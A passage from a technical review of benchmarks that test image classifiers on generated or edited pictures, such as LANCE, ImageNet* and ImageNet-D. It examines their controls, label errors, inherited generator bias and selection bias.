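The reconstruction control changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, much less than ImageNet-E's control did. The random edits are a useful second control because they go through the whole editing process. They lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.0 point, so editing in general probably does not explain all of its 5.8-point drop on LANCE's edits. But CLIP lost 6.1 points on the random edits, so LANCE's choice of phrases added only 1.9 points to its drop. By top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the classifier's five best guesses,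 LANCE's edits were no harder overall than the random ones.

The comparison with the originals has another weakness, because some classes yielded more usable edits than others. For example, a classifier might recognise 90 percent of the photographs in one class and 60 percent in another, or 75 percent overall if the classes are the same size. If the first class yields 20 edits and the second 60, accuracy on the edits will be 67.5 percent even if the edits have no effect. LANCE produced many edits for "swimming cap", and classifiers did especially badly on them. The accuracy drop should therefore be measured by comparing each edit with its own original, or by weighting the originals by their number of edits.

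The samples are also small, which makes the ranking of the four models uncertain. Each drop in the LANCE column has a standard error of roughly two to three points if the pictures are treated as independent. The printed accuracies on originals correspond to 576 photographs, not 750, since 56.25 percent of 750 is not a whole number.

### Dog breeds and other clues

To find patterns within a class, the program groups similar changes of wording and identifies groups that strongly affect the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Using this method, the team found that ResNet-50 relies on the dogs' breed to recognise a dog sled. When schnauzers replaced the huskies in one picture, the classifier no longer labelled it "dog sled". Changing the dogs to other popular sled breeds also lowered its confidence in that label. The team suggests that the training photographs showed few schnauzers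 pulling sleds.

Adding noise or blur to the images could not have revealed this effect of the dogs' breed, and a tester would have had to suspect it already to include it in a fixed benchmark. But the finding remains a hypothesis about ResNet-50, because the image editor may have changed the harness or the sled along with the dogs. Photographs of real sled teams of different breeds would be a stronger test.

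The team urges similar caution about single examples, such as a seat belt that became harder to recognise when its buckle turned gold. To test one pattern more widely, it turned photographs from all 15 classes into paintings. ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player".

Across the four models, changes of background affected confidence the most, followed by changes of domain. But the editor copies less of the original image for background edits than for the other kinds, which leaves more room for unwanted changes. People rated background edits the least successful of the five kinds, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. The change in confidence is measured as an absolute difference, so gains count as well as losses, and even a reconstruction would score above zero. Some of the apparent sensitivity to background may therefore come from unwanted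 changes to the image.

### How much of the drop could be label errors?

Fifteen people rated a random sample of 50 edited pictures, and on average they judged the original label still plausible 95 percent of the time. The correction for out-of-class images described at the start gives a rough idea of how much the other 5 percent could affect the results. That effect depends on how often a classifier still gives the original label when the object is gone.

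| | Measured drop | Corrected, if it never gives the old label | Corrected, if it gives the old label half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| CLIP | 8.0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

In the least favourable case, label errors account for ConvNeXt's entire drop and about two thirds of ResNet-50's. That case is probably too pessimistic, because classifiers rely on surroundings for these classes and may still predict "space bar" when a picture shows a desk. But 50 pictures are too few to establish that the error rate is 5 percent, and if it were just over 7 percent, label errors would account for ResNet-50's entire drop in the least favourable case. Raters were also asked only whether the label was plausible, which is a looser standard than whether the object was clearly there.

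Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that failed edits can confound the drop in accuracy, but consider the problem largely mitigated because such failures are rare. However, the classifier's extra errors are also rare. ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop amounts to about 46 of the 781 pictures, and a 5 percent rate of failed edits would affect about 39.

Their other main reply is that accuracy on the reconstructions was nearly identical to accuracy on the originals, which shows that inversion does little harm on average. But the reconstructions involve no edit, so they cannot measure harm done by editing. The edited pictures were much further from the originals, with an FID of 55.4 compared with 13.6 for the reconstructions. That difference reflects more than damage, because an edit that turns a photo into a painting should raise FID even if it is flawless. The random edits had an FID of 51.6, so they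 are a better guide to the harm done by editing, although nobody reported how many of them kept their labels.

Raters gave the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 4.5 for making only relevant changes, but 3.7 for carrying out the requested edit. The team also listed the most common failures:

- The new caption may conflict with the label, as with a purple howler monkey.
- The picture may be of poor quality, with part of a limb missing.
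- The edit may remove the labelled object, as when a typewriter with a space bar becomes a stapler.
- The new caption may make no visual sense, as when a photo becomes a "video".
- The generator may add changes that reflect its own biases.

### Bias inherited from the generator

Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in the caption also made the person in the image muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" also altered apparent race, and the word "stylish" could add makeup. Errors that a tester attributes to the word "lifeguard" may therefore come from the change in gender or body shape.

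The generator's bias can also affect the labelled object. LANCE changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption of a picture labelled "miniskirt", and the generator subtly changed her clothes as well. Prabhu and colleagues concede that such a picture is not strictly a counterfactual. Raters reported ethical concerns about roughly 2 percent of the sample, and the team then looked through the whole dataset and excluded eight more pictures. This check removes offensive images, but it would not catch a subtle change that the generator makes whenever a particular word appears.

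### Convolutional networks and transformers

Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, used null-text inversion to edit 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested 24 classifiers on the results. The edits changed colour, context, drawing style, weather or texture. They wrote caption templates such as "A [class] in the snow" and chose ones that suited each kind of object, rather than having a language model rewrite the captions. Drawings were the hardest, with ResNet-50's accuracy falling from 73.3 percent to 40.0 percent.

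Mofayezi and Medghalchi concluded that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers, but their own figures do not show a consistent difference between the two. Their conclusion also appears to conflict with ImageNet-E, where ViT-B lost less than ResNet-50 on complex backgrounds, and with Pascal-EA, where transformers kept more of their scores than CNNs after appearance edits. The table averages Mofayezi and Medghalchi's results for colour, drawing and weather, the three categories with templates for every kind of object.

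| | Type | Originals (%) | Edits (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 73.3 | 51.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 74.1 | 55.6 | 18.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | CNN | 80.1 | 58.5 | 21.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | CNN | 80.1 | 61.7 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 80.2 | 59.5 | 20.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 82.1 | 61.9 | 20.2 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 82.5 | 59.4 | 23.1 |

Whether CNNs or transformers lose less accuracy depends on which networks one compares. ConvNeXt-B lost less than Swin-B, which fits the headline, but ViT-B/32 lost less than ResNet-50. The loss for ViT-B/16 falls between those of two CNNs with almost the same accuracy on the original images.

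The texture results are harder to interpret because their templates cover only furniture, tools and structures, while the original accuracy covers every kind of object. Some kinds are easier to recognise than others. In a separate test on animals, for example, ResNet-50 recognised 85 percent of the unedited photographs.

Factors other than the editing method can therefore explain most of the disagreement. LANCE used the same inversion technique and found similar drops for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and neither lost accuracy on reconstructions. Editing artifacts could still affect the two kinds of network differently. Mofayezi and Medghalchi report neither a reconstruction control nor a human check of the labels, so an unknown share of their drops comes from generator errors. Testing the same classifiers on the same photographs with a second editor would help separate these effects.

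Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on drawings from 40.0 to 43.6 percent. AugMix raised it to 48.0 percent and improved accuracy in every other category.

### Editors that follow instructions

Newer editors take an image and a written instruction, so the tester no longer has to caption and invert the image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) introduced one such editor and a benchmark of 1,026 editing tasks. These editors are also cheap enough for large test sets. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), Qwen-Image-3.0 completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits for about 643 yuan, although that work used the edited images for training.

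These editors still make unrequested changes. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), a vision-language model checks the edits by answering yes-or-no questions about what should and should not have changed, and people then inspect the remaining pictures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a modern version of the reconstruction control, in which the editor is told to preserve the content. Like LANCE's control, this one misses damage that appears only with a real edit.

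In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) look for such damage in the edited pictures themselves. Their program marks the target object, aligns the two pictures and counts the pixels that changed. It accepts an edit if more than 10 percent of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30 percent of those outside it changed. On 128 edits, this check agreed with one person 90 percent of the time and with another 95 percent of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. The 30 percent limit is loose, though, and counting pixels does not distinguish a requested change inside the object from an unrequested one.

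Ding and colleagues also repeated their test of a vision-language model with two editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The main consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.01. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a deliberately weaker editor. One model's decisions had a sensitivity of 82.1 percent to edits made with Qwen-Image-Edit and 74.9 percent to edits made with FLUX.1 Kontext. Relative trends held across the two editors, but scores from different editors should not be compared directly. Both studies concern models that reason in words, so neither updates LANCE's figures for image classifiers.

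Inherited bias remains a concern with the newer tools. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) measures unrequested changes to race, gender and skin tone, and tests whether describing the person's features in the instruction reduces these changes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) limits the edit by instructing the editor to change only the face and leave clothing, pose and background alone. It allows hairstyle and accessories to change if the new face requires it. A change in hairstyle could still be a confound, because hair length affected the error rate in the GAN audit of gender classifiers.

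## ImageNet*: when the generator changes more than was asked

Testers who generate images from text alone cannot run the reconstruction control used for LANCE and ImageNet-E, and may not notice that the generated images of a class differ from the photographs in the training data. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used pictures of plates to show how much this can mislead a tester.

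### Plates in the grass

One test measured how well a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognises a plate lying in grass. Stable Diffusion generated the test images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier got only 2 percent of them right. Taken alone, this result suggests that a grass background makes plates very hard for the classifier to recognise.

But the generated plates were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. Stable Diffusion left the food out even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate", so asking for grass was not the cause. Vendrow and colleagues then replaced "plate" in the prompt with an artificial word fitted to ImageNet's photographs of plates. With the new word, the generator drew plates of food, and the team could ask for grass and for an empty plate separately. They did the same for all 1,000 classes and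 called the result ImageNet*.

| Word used in the prompt | Requested change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "plate" | In the grass | 2 |
| Fitted word | None | 90 |
| Fitted word | In the grass | 75 |
| Fitted word | Empty | 6 |

Grass lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15 points and an empty plate lowered it by 84, so the missing food is enough to explain nearly all of the failure in the original test. The plates generated from the ordinary word may also have differed from ImageNet's in style or camera angle, but accuracy was already too close to zero to measure any further effect.

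Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. This is a good design because it separates the two explanations without using a generator. They say the photographs confirm that emptiness causes the failure, but they report only the predicted class for individual photographs, not accuracy over a larger set. The photographs therefore support the explanation but don't show how large either effect is.

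Image search can introduce the same confound. When the team searched Bing for "plate with utensils", almost all the plates in the results were also empty.

It is also unclear whether an empty plate belongs to the class. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that lists each sense of a word separately, and one sense of "plate" in Open English WordNet is "a main course served on a plate". ImageNet's photographs would fit that sense. If the class is based on it, a classifier is right to reject the empty plates. Grass would still not be the main problem, but the 2 percent would reflect the label more than the classifier.

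### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for fitting a word, called textual inversion, so that people could ask for pictures of their own cat or teapot. A text-to-image generator splits a prompt into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each in a table. Textual inversion adds an invented word to that table and searches for the vector that best describes a set of photographs. Gal and colleagues typically used three to five photographs, while Vendrow and colleagues used the ImageNet training photographs of each class, about 1,200 on average.

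At each round of the search, the program takes one of the photographs, compresses it and adds a random amount of noise. It puts the invented word into a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a …", and the generator predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the word's vector to make the prediction more accurate. The aim is to find

$$v_{\text{plate}}=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb E_{z,\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,c_\theta(y_v)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

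Here $z$ is a compressed photograph of a plate, $z_t$ is the same photograph with noise $\epsilon$ at step $t$, and $y_v$ is the sentence containing the new word with vector $v$. The text encoder $c_\theta$ turns the sentence into numbers that steer the noise predictor $\epsilon_\theta$. The best vector is the one that lets the generator predict the noise most accurately, on average over the photographs of plates.

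This is the same objective that trained the generator, except that the generator is now frozen and only $v$ can change. If most of the photographs show food, a vector that steers the generator toward food will usually give better predictions, even if nobody has noticed or described the food. Because the generator is frozen, other words keep their meaning, so the new word can be combined with phrases such as "in the grass". DreamBooth retrains the generator instead, which can capture a subject more fully but may damage what the generator already draws well.

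Fitted words help most when a class name describes little. Vendrow and colleagues also learned words for aircraft types, such as the E-170, and for pet breeds, but they only show examples of these.

Unlike the null-text inversion in LANCE, textual inversion does not reproduce any particular photograph, so ImageNet* has no pairs of images showing the same plate with and without grass. Its images are counterfactual only as a set, meaning that the plates in the grass should resemble ImageNet's plates overall, apart from the grass.

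A closely fitted word can also be harder to place in new scenes. Gal and colleagues found that vectors far from those of real words capture more details of the subject than vectors near them, but are harder to edit. A closely fitted word for "plate" might therefore produce convincing plates but no grass.

The search is also slow. Gal and colleagues needed about two hours per word to run 5,000 rounds on two graphics processors. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds per class, which would take about 50 days for 1,000 classes at that speed. They published the finished vectors, so other testers can skip this step.

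### Filtering for the class and for the change

Some generated pictures lack the object and others lack the requested change, so Vendrow and colleagues scored each picture twice with CLIP. For plates in the grass, they compared each one with the captions "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and kept it only if both scores were high enough.

The threshold for the class was the 20th percentile of the scores of real ImageNet validation photographs. The threshold for the change was chosen by inspecting a few generated pictures at several score levels and taking the lowest level at which all the inspected pictures showed the change.

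The class filter is designed to reject about a fifth of real photographs, yet it passed 92.6 percent of the ImageNet* pictures with no requested change. At least by CLIP's measure, the generated pictures are more typical of their class than real ones. They may be clearer, or CLIP may score them higher because it may have helped to generate them. In either case, ImageNet* probably has too few of the awkward photographs that make ImageNet hard.

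With both filters, the share of pictures that passed varied widely:

| Requested change | Pictures kept (%) |
|---|---|
| In bright sunlight | 89.9 |
| In the grass | 80.3 |
| In the snow | 73.2 |
| In the rain | 48.3 |
| Orange | 41.0 |
| Embroidery | 33.0 |
| With a person | 29.9 |

Because the filters left some classes with few or no pictures, the team counted only classes with at least five pictures. It averaged accuracy across these classes and compared the result with the average for unchanged pictures of the same classes. Averaging by class prevents classes with many usable edits from having more influence on the result, as they did in LANCE's comparison. The changes still cover different sets of classes, so the accuracy drops for rain and sunlight are not strictly comparable. The filters may also have removed difficult but valid pictures within a class, an error that Dünkel and colleagues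 later measured in a CLIP filter.

The team showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 pictures, mixing images from ImageNet* or Bing with real ImageNet photographs. Five workers saw each grid and selected every picture that showed a given class or a given change. They selected the ImageNet* pictures more often than the Bing pictures on both tasks, and filtering further raised the share they selected. ImageNet* also had higher CLIP scores than images retrieved from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, but CLIP may score images from related generators higher, so this is weaker evidence than the workers' choices.

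None of these checks would have exposed the original problem. An empty plate in the grass matches "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and a worker would reasonably select it for both. The filters are meant to remove pictures that fail to show the requested object or background, but a picture can show both and still contain a confound.

### Which changes track ordinary accuracy

The released benchmark covers 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, colour, style and accompanying objects. Vendrow and colleagues generated 50 pictures per class for each change, or 1.15 million in all before filtering. They tested ImageNet classifiers available by early 2023 that varied widely in design, training method and input size.

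They described each change by two numbers. One is its average accuracy drop across the classifiers. The other shows whether classifiers that do better on unchanged pictures also do better on changed ones. To find it, they plotted each classifier's two accuracies against each other and fitted a line:

$$A_{\text{changed}}\approx a+b\,A_{\text{unchanged}}.$$

The slope $b$ is the number of points that a classifier tends to gain on changed pictures for each point it gains on unchanged ones. If $b$ is 0.5 and one classifier scores 80 percent on unchanged pictures and 60 on changed ones, a classifier that scores 90 on unchanged pictures would be expected to score 65 on changed ones. The second classifier is better on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 25 points instead of 20, so ranking the two by accuracy drop alone would place it below the first.

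Background changes had higher slopes than lighting changes, and changes to the object, such as its colour, were in between. For example, placing objects in water or under studio lights lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but better classifiers recovered more of the loss from water. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other changes on both measures.

If the classifiers themselves account for these slopes, a developer can expect general improvements on ImageNet to help with new backgrounds, while unusual light may need separate work. But out-of-class images can also flatten a slope, because they shrink the measured gaps between classifiers. If they made up 20 percent of the changed pictures and every classifier did equally badly on them, a slope of 1 would appear as 0.8. The words "studio lighting" could also lead the generator to add a plain backdrop or change the camera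 angle. Researchers would have to rule out both effects before attributing the low slope to light itself.

### Copying ImageNet's habits

The fitted word for "plate" adds food to the generated images because the training photographs have food in common, and it can add anything else they have in common. Gal and colleagues used this effect to reduce a bias. They learned a new word for "doctor" from a small, deliberately diverse set of pictures, and the generated doctors varied more in apparent gender and ethnicity. A word learned from photographs with little variety would presumably make the generated images less varied.

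ImageNet is narrow in several ways. According to MIT News, the ObjectNet team set out to avoid biases toward objects seen head-on, in iconic positions, or in their usual settings, such as plates stacked in a kitchen. In the talk *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, Mądry, one of Vendrow's co-authors, traced biases in ImageNet to choices made in collecting and selecting its pictures, and described how leading models exploit those biases. How a class looks also depends on where the pictures come from. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) rebuilt ImageNet by searching LAION's captions and found that the result looked "distinctly unlike the original".

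The tench, a kind of fish, shows how this could spoil a test. In *When data is messy*, Willison describes researchers who looked for the pixels that mattered most to a network in pictures of tench. They found fingers on a green background, because most of the photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. A word fitted to such photographs would probably make the generator add fingers too. A classifier that relies on the fingers might then pass every test that puts the tench in snow or rain. Matching the generator to the training photographs removes an unwanted difference from the test, but it can also preserve a shortcut that the test should detect.

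The better choice of word therefore depends on the question. The fitted word is better for measuring how grass affects a classifier when everything else is familiar. The ordinary word tests the classifier on plates unlike those it trained on, which may be closer to the images it will be given in use. The 2 percent figure correctly measured accuracy on mostly empty plates in grass, but attributing it to the grass would have been a mistake. A developer who did so might collect more photographs of picnics and still have a classifier that fails on empty plates.

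### Testing the unchanged prompt first

Running the classifier on pictures generated from "a photo of a plate", with no requested change, would have revealed the problem before the grass test. If accuracy is already low on these pictures, the classifier has trouble with the generated plates themselves. In further examples with plates and stages, Vendrow and colleagues found that pictures made with the ordinary class name gave low accuracy whatever change they requested. With the fitted words, accuracy was higher on the unchanged pictures, which made it easy to see the large drops for plates with blueberries and for empty stages with no audience.

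The check has to cover each class separately. Dünkel and colleagues combined fitted words with changes of adjustable strength, and measured an average gain of six points over 100 classes from the words alone. Seven classes gaining 85 points each would produce that average even if the other 93 did not improve.

Subtracting the unchanged result does not always correct for the generator. If accuracy on unchanged plates is 5 percent, a grass background can lower it by at most 5 points, so the measured effect would be small even if the background were very harmful. In that case the tester has to improve the pictures or leave the class out.

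Like a reconstruction control, the check misses confounds that appear only when the generator makes the requested change. The 15-point drop on ImageNet* could include the effects of a smaller plate or less food in the images set in grass. To find such confounds, someone has to look through the images, suspect a particular difference, and then generate images with only that difference, as Vendrow and colleagues did with the empty plates.

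A result for one generator may not hold for another. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to identify which generator had made a picture. With only ten training pictures per generator, a ResNet-50 was right 61 percent of the time. With the full training set, it was right 99.43 percent of the time, even after the researchers cut the pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled them. These consistent differences may not affect whether a classifier recognises a plate, but the only way to know is to repeat the check for each generator.

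Generated images still need to be checked, even when they look more attractive. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examines why modern text-to-image models are still unreliable sources of training images for classifiers. The likely causes include distorted texture and structure, drift from the distribution of real images, and a loss of variety. Those experiments concern training, but a test set with the same faults would also misrepresent the photographs it stands for.

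## ImageNet-D: keeping only the images that models get wrong

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) kept only the generated pictures that several models had misclassified, whereas the filters for ImageNet* favour pictures that CLIP scores as typical of their class.

Before this selection, ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, recognised about 95 percent of the generated pictures, compared with 74.64 percent of ImageNet photographs. After the selection, other classifiers scored up to 60 percentage points lower on the remaining pictures than on ImageNet. The second result alone would make the generator's pictures seem much harder to classify than the full collection was for CLIP.

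### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 pictures

Zhang and colleagues started with 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, such as backpacks, benches and ladles. They paired each class with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an earlier dataset called Broden, which gives 61,811 pairs. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

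Four models then classified the pictures: CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher resolution, a CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network, and an ordinary ResNet-50. The team kept a picture only if all four got it wrong. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket".

Graduate students checked the remaining pictures first, and Mechanical Turk workers then checked the labels. According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D*, workers were asked whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as one. Zhang and colleagues accepted a "yes" to either question. Ten workers judged each picture, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who failed a hidden check, for example by calling a ladle a chair. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09 percent agreement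 on a sample of the pictures.

The workers judged only the intended label, not whether the models' answer was also reasonable. This matters for objects with overlapping uses. For example, a deep ladle might pass as a small bowl, but a classifier that answers "bowl" would still be marked wrong.

The final set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 have changed backgrounds, 498 have changed textures and 573 have changed materials. For a separate training experiment, the team used 111,098 generated pictures that the models used for selection had classified correctly. If both sets came from the same pool, the final set is at most about 4 percent of that pool.

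### Why CLIP did so well on the pool

CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.79 percent of the pictures with changed backgrounds, 94.02 percent of those with changed textures and 93.75 percent of those with changed materials, but only 66.91 percent of ObjectNet's photographs. CLIP may have scored so high on the pool because it had fewer answers to choose from, since picking one of 113 classes is easier than picking one of 1,000. The paper doesn't state which list of classes it used for the pool. If it used the same list for ObjectNet, the list cannot explain the difference of almost 30 points.

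The 113 classes do not seem to be especially easy. The study's baseline ResNet-50 scored 65.82 percent on ImageNet, about ten points less than an ordinary ResNet-50 scores on the whole validation set. This is probably because the study's ImageNet figures cover only these 113 classes and the classes are harder than average, although a difference in how the ResNet-50 was trained could also explain the gap.

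The pictures themselves are probably a larger part of the explanation. A prompt that names one object tends to produce a clear view of it, whereas ObjectNet's photographers deliberately turned objects to unusual angles. There is also some evidence that generated classes are easier to tell apart. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on real photographs scored 73.0 percent. For 12 of 13 generators, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on that generator's pictures scored higher, usually above 90 percent. The exception, at 51.6 percent, was Stable Diffusion 2.1. ImageNet-D was made with that generator, so the pattern may not apply here.

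Zhang and colleagues report no results for plain prompts, such as "a backpack", so their pool results are consistent with the changes having a small harmful effect or none.

### How selection lowers a score

Suppose a generator makes 100,000 pictures and a tester keeps the 5,000 that model A gets wrong. Model B also gets 5,000 wrong, mostly the same ones. Model C gets 15,000 wrong, but most of those are pictures that A gets right.

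| | Errors in the whole pool | Errors on A's 5,000 failures | Accuracy on the pool (%) | Accuracy on A's failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 | 4,000 | 95 | 20 |
| C | 15,000 | 1,500 | 85 | 70 |

On the selected pictures, A appears useless and C appears to be the best of the three, although C is the worst on the pool. This is selection bias: the way the tester chose the pictures determines much of the result. If $S$ is the event that all the selecting models are wrong, accuracy on the selected set is

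$$A_{\text{selected}}=1-P(\text{tested model wrong}\mid S).$$

The tested model's error rate on the whole pool also depends on how common $S$ is and on how often the model fails elsewhere:

$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{wrong}\mid S)\,P(S)+P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{not }S)\,\big(1-P(S)\big).$$

A ResNet-101 gets 87 percent of ImageNet-D wrong. If ImageNet-D makes up 4 percent of the pool it was selected from, those failures add only about 3.5 percentage points to the model's error rate on the whole pool. The rest of its error rate depends on the other 96 percent of the images, and Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy on those.

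Selection may also change which kind of edit appears hardest. Changed backgrounds were the easiest group for CLIP ViT-L/14 in the pool but the hardest group in ImageNet-D for 19 of the 20 image classifiers tested on it. The reversal may have other causes, since the models differ, but it is a reason not to rank backgrounds, textures and materials by their ImageNet-D scores.

### Do the failures carry over to other models?

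Images selected because a model gets them wrong will be hard for that model. Zhang and colleagues argue that images several models all get wrong are also hard for models that took no part in the selection. To test this, they built sets from the shared failures of one to eight models and measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 and two vision-language models from 2023, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, on each set. Accuracy fell as more models were used for selection, though more slowly beyond four, and the team chose four.

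This result does show that the failures are not specific to one network. One possible reason is that models of different design and training tend to fail in similar ways, which *ImageNet-X* (2023) found after labeling ImageNet's validation photographs by factors such as pose, size and lighting. But images with wrong labels would also count as failures for other models, because almost every good model will disagree with those labels, so the argument depends on the human check.

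The team also selected shared failures from ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet | Shared failures from ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

All three models did worse on the selected ImageNet photographs than on ImageNet-D, even though the photographs had no generated backgrounds, textures or materials. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are about as good as natural ones for finding failures that carry over to other models. But the result also shows that selection alone can produce a drop as large as the one the paper presents as a loss of robustness. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the effect of selection, because selecting failures would have concentrated ImageNet's labelling errors,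 and the paper doesn't mention anyone checking the photographs.

An experiment suggests that some failures come from unfamiliarity with generated pictures. The team trained a ResNet-18 further on either extra ImageNet photographs or the same number of generated pictures that the selecting models had classified correctly.

| Extra training pictures | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
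|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training with the generated pictures rather than extra photographs added 17.46 points on ImageNet-D but only 1.34 points on ObjectNet's real photographs. The network may have learned to recognise objects in odd surroundings, as the team suggests, but given the small gain on ObjectNet, it may instead have learned how Stable Diffusion draws each class, or which backgrounds and materials were on the list.

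### Rankings when CLIP helps to choose the pictures

Three of the four models used to select the images are versions of CLIP, which should put other versions of CLIP at a disadvantage. Yet the three other CLIP versions each scored about 22 percent on ImageNet-D, while the 17 classifiers trained on ImageNet scored between 7 and 14 percent. CLIP's advantage on these pictures may therefore be larger than the gap in scores. Accuracy on the whole pool would help to test this, but the paper reports it only for CLIP ViT-L/14.

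The three versions of CLIP score within 0.4 points of each other on ImageNet-D, although their ImageNet accuracies range from 62.48 to 67.95 percent. They might be equally good at handling unusual backgrounds, or the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy might share more errors with the CLIP models used to select the images.

The models used to select the images should score zero on them, and Zhang and colleagues leave these models out of their main comparison. However, the baseline in their comparison of training methods is a ResNet-50 that scores 10.22 percent. Either it is not the ResNet-50 used for selection or it was tested under different conditions, and the paper doesn't explain why it scores above zero.

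In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied more systematically how selection affects rankings, using 18 language models and four sets of text questions. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal features and discarded the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. On one dataset, most of the language models scored 80 to 90 percent before selection, and none scored above 45 percent after selection with the strongest model.

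The models' ranking depended on which model was used to select the questions. Models built on the same pretrained network as the selecting model almost always fell in the ranking, and none rose. Human annotators also agreed least on the questions that were kept. Phang and colleagues suggest selecting with several different models to reduce the unfairness, but they expect this would still favour questions that annotators disagree on. ImageNet-D uses several models, although three of them are closely related. The experiment used text, so it shows what can go wrong but not how much ImageNet-D's ranking is distorted.

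The same caution applies to the paper's results for training methods. AugMix, stylized training and two other methods all reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C, but none raised its accuracy on ImageNet-D, and AugMix lowered that accuracy from 10.22 to 8.75 percent. Zhang and colleagues infer that ImageNet-C doesn't measure robustness to the changes in their set. But AugMix helped on ImageNet-E's complex backgrounds, so it may also help with ordinary generated backgrounds and fail only on the few that were kept because the selecting models got them wrong.

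### A two-way question for vision-language models

A vision-language model may answer with a name that is not on the list of classes. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to identify the main object from two options, the correct class and one wrong class. MiniGPT-4 scored 16.81 points lower on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, and LLaVA scored 29.67 points lower.

These drops are not comparable with the 50 or 60 points lost by ordinary classifiers, because a model that guesses between two options gets half of them right. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

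$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2s-1.$$

By this formula, the share of images that MiniGPT-4 answered without guessing fell from 78 percent on the ImageNet photographs to 44 percent on the ImageNet-D pictures. LLaVA's accuracy of 49.65 percent on ImageNet-D is no better than guessing. Its accuracy on pictures with changed materials was 36.28 percent, worse than guessing, so these pictures must often have led it to the wrong option.

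The drop between the two sets reflects both harder pictures and wrong answers that are harder to reject. The wrong option was always the incorrect class that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every picture in ImageNet-D, so for those pictures the wrong option was the class it ranked first. For an ordinary photograph that it classifies correctly, the wrong option is the class it ranks second. LLaVA also uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to process images, so it is not fully independent of the models used to select the pictures.

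*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) finds the opposite problem in other multiple-choice tests, where wrong options that are easy to rule out inflate the scores. In both cases, the score depends on the options as well as the picture.

Small differences between versions of a model can also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that LLaVA-NeXT scored 64.76 percent, below the older LLaVA-1.5 at 71.95 percent, despite doing better on other benchmarks. That version of LLaVA-NeXT had a 34-billion-parameter language model, and a smaller version scored 72.90 percent, according to the supplement.

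### Later results

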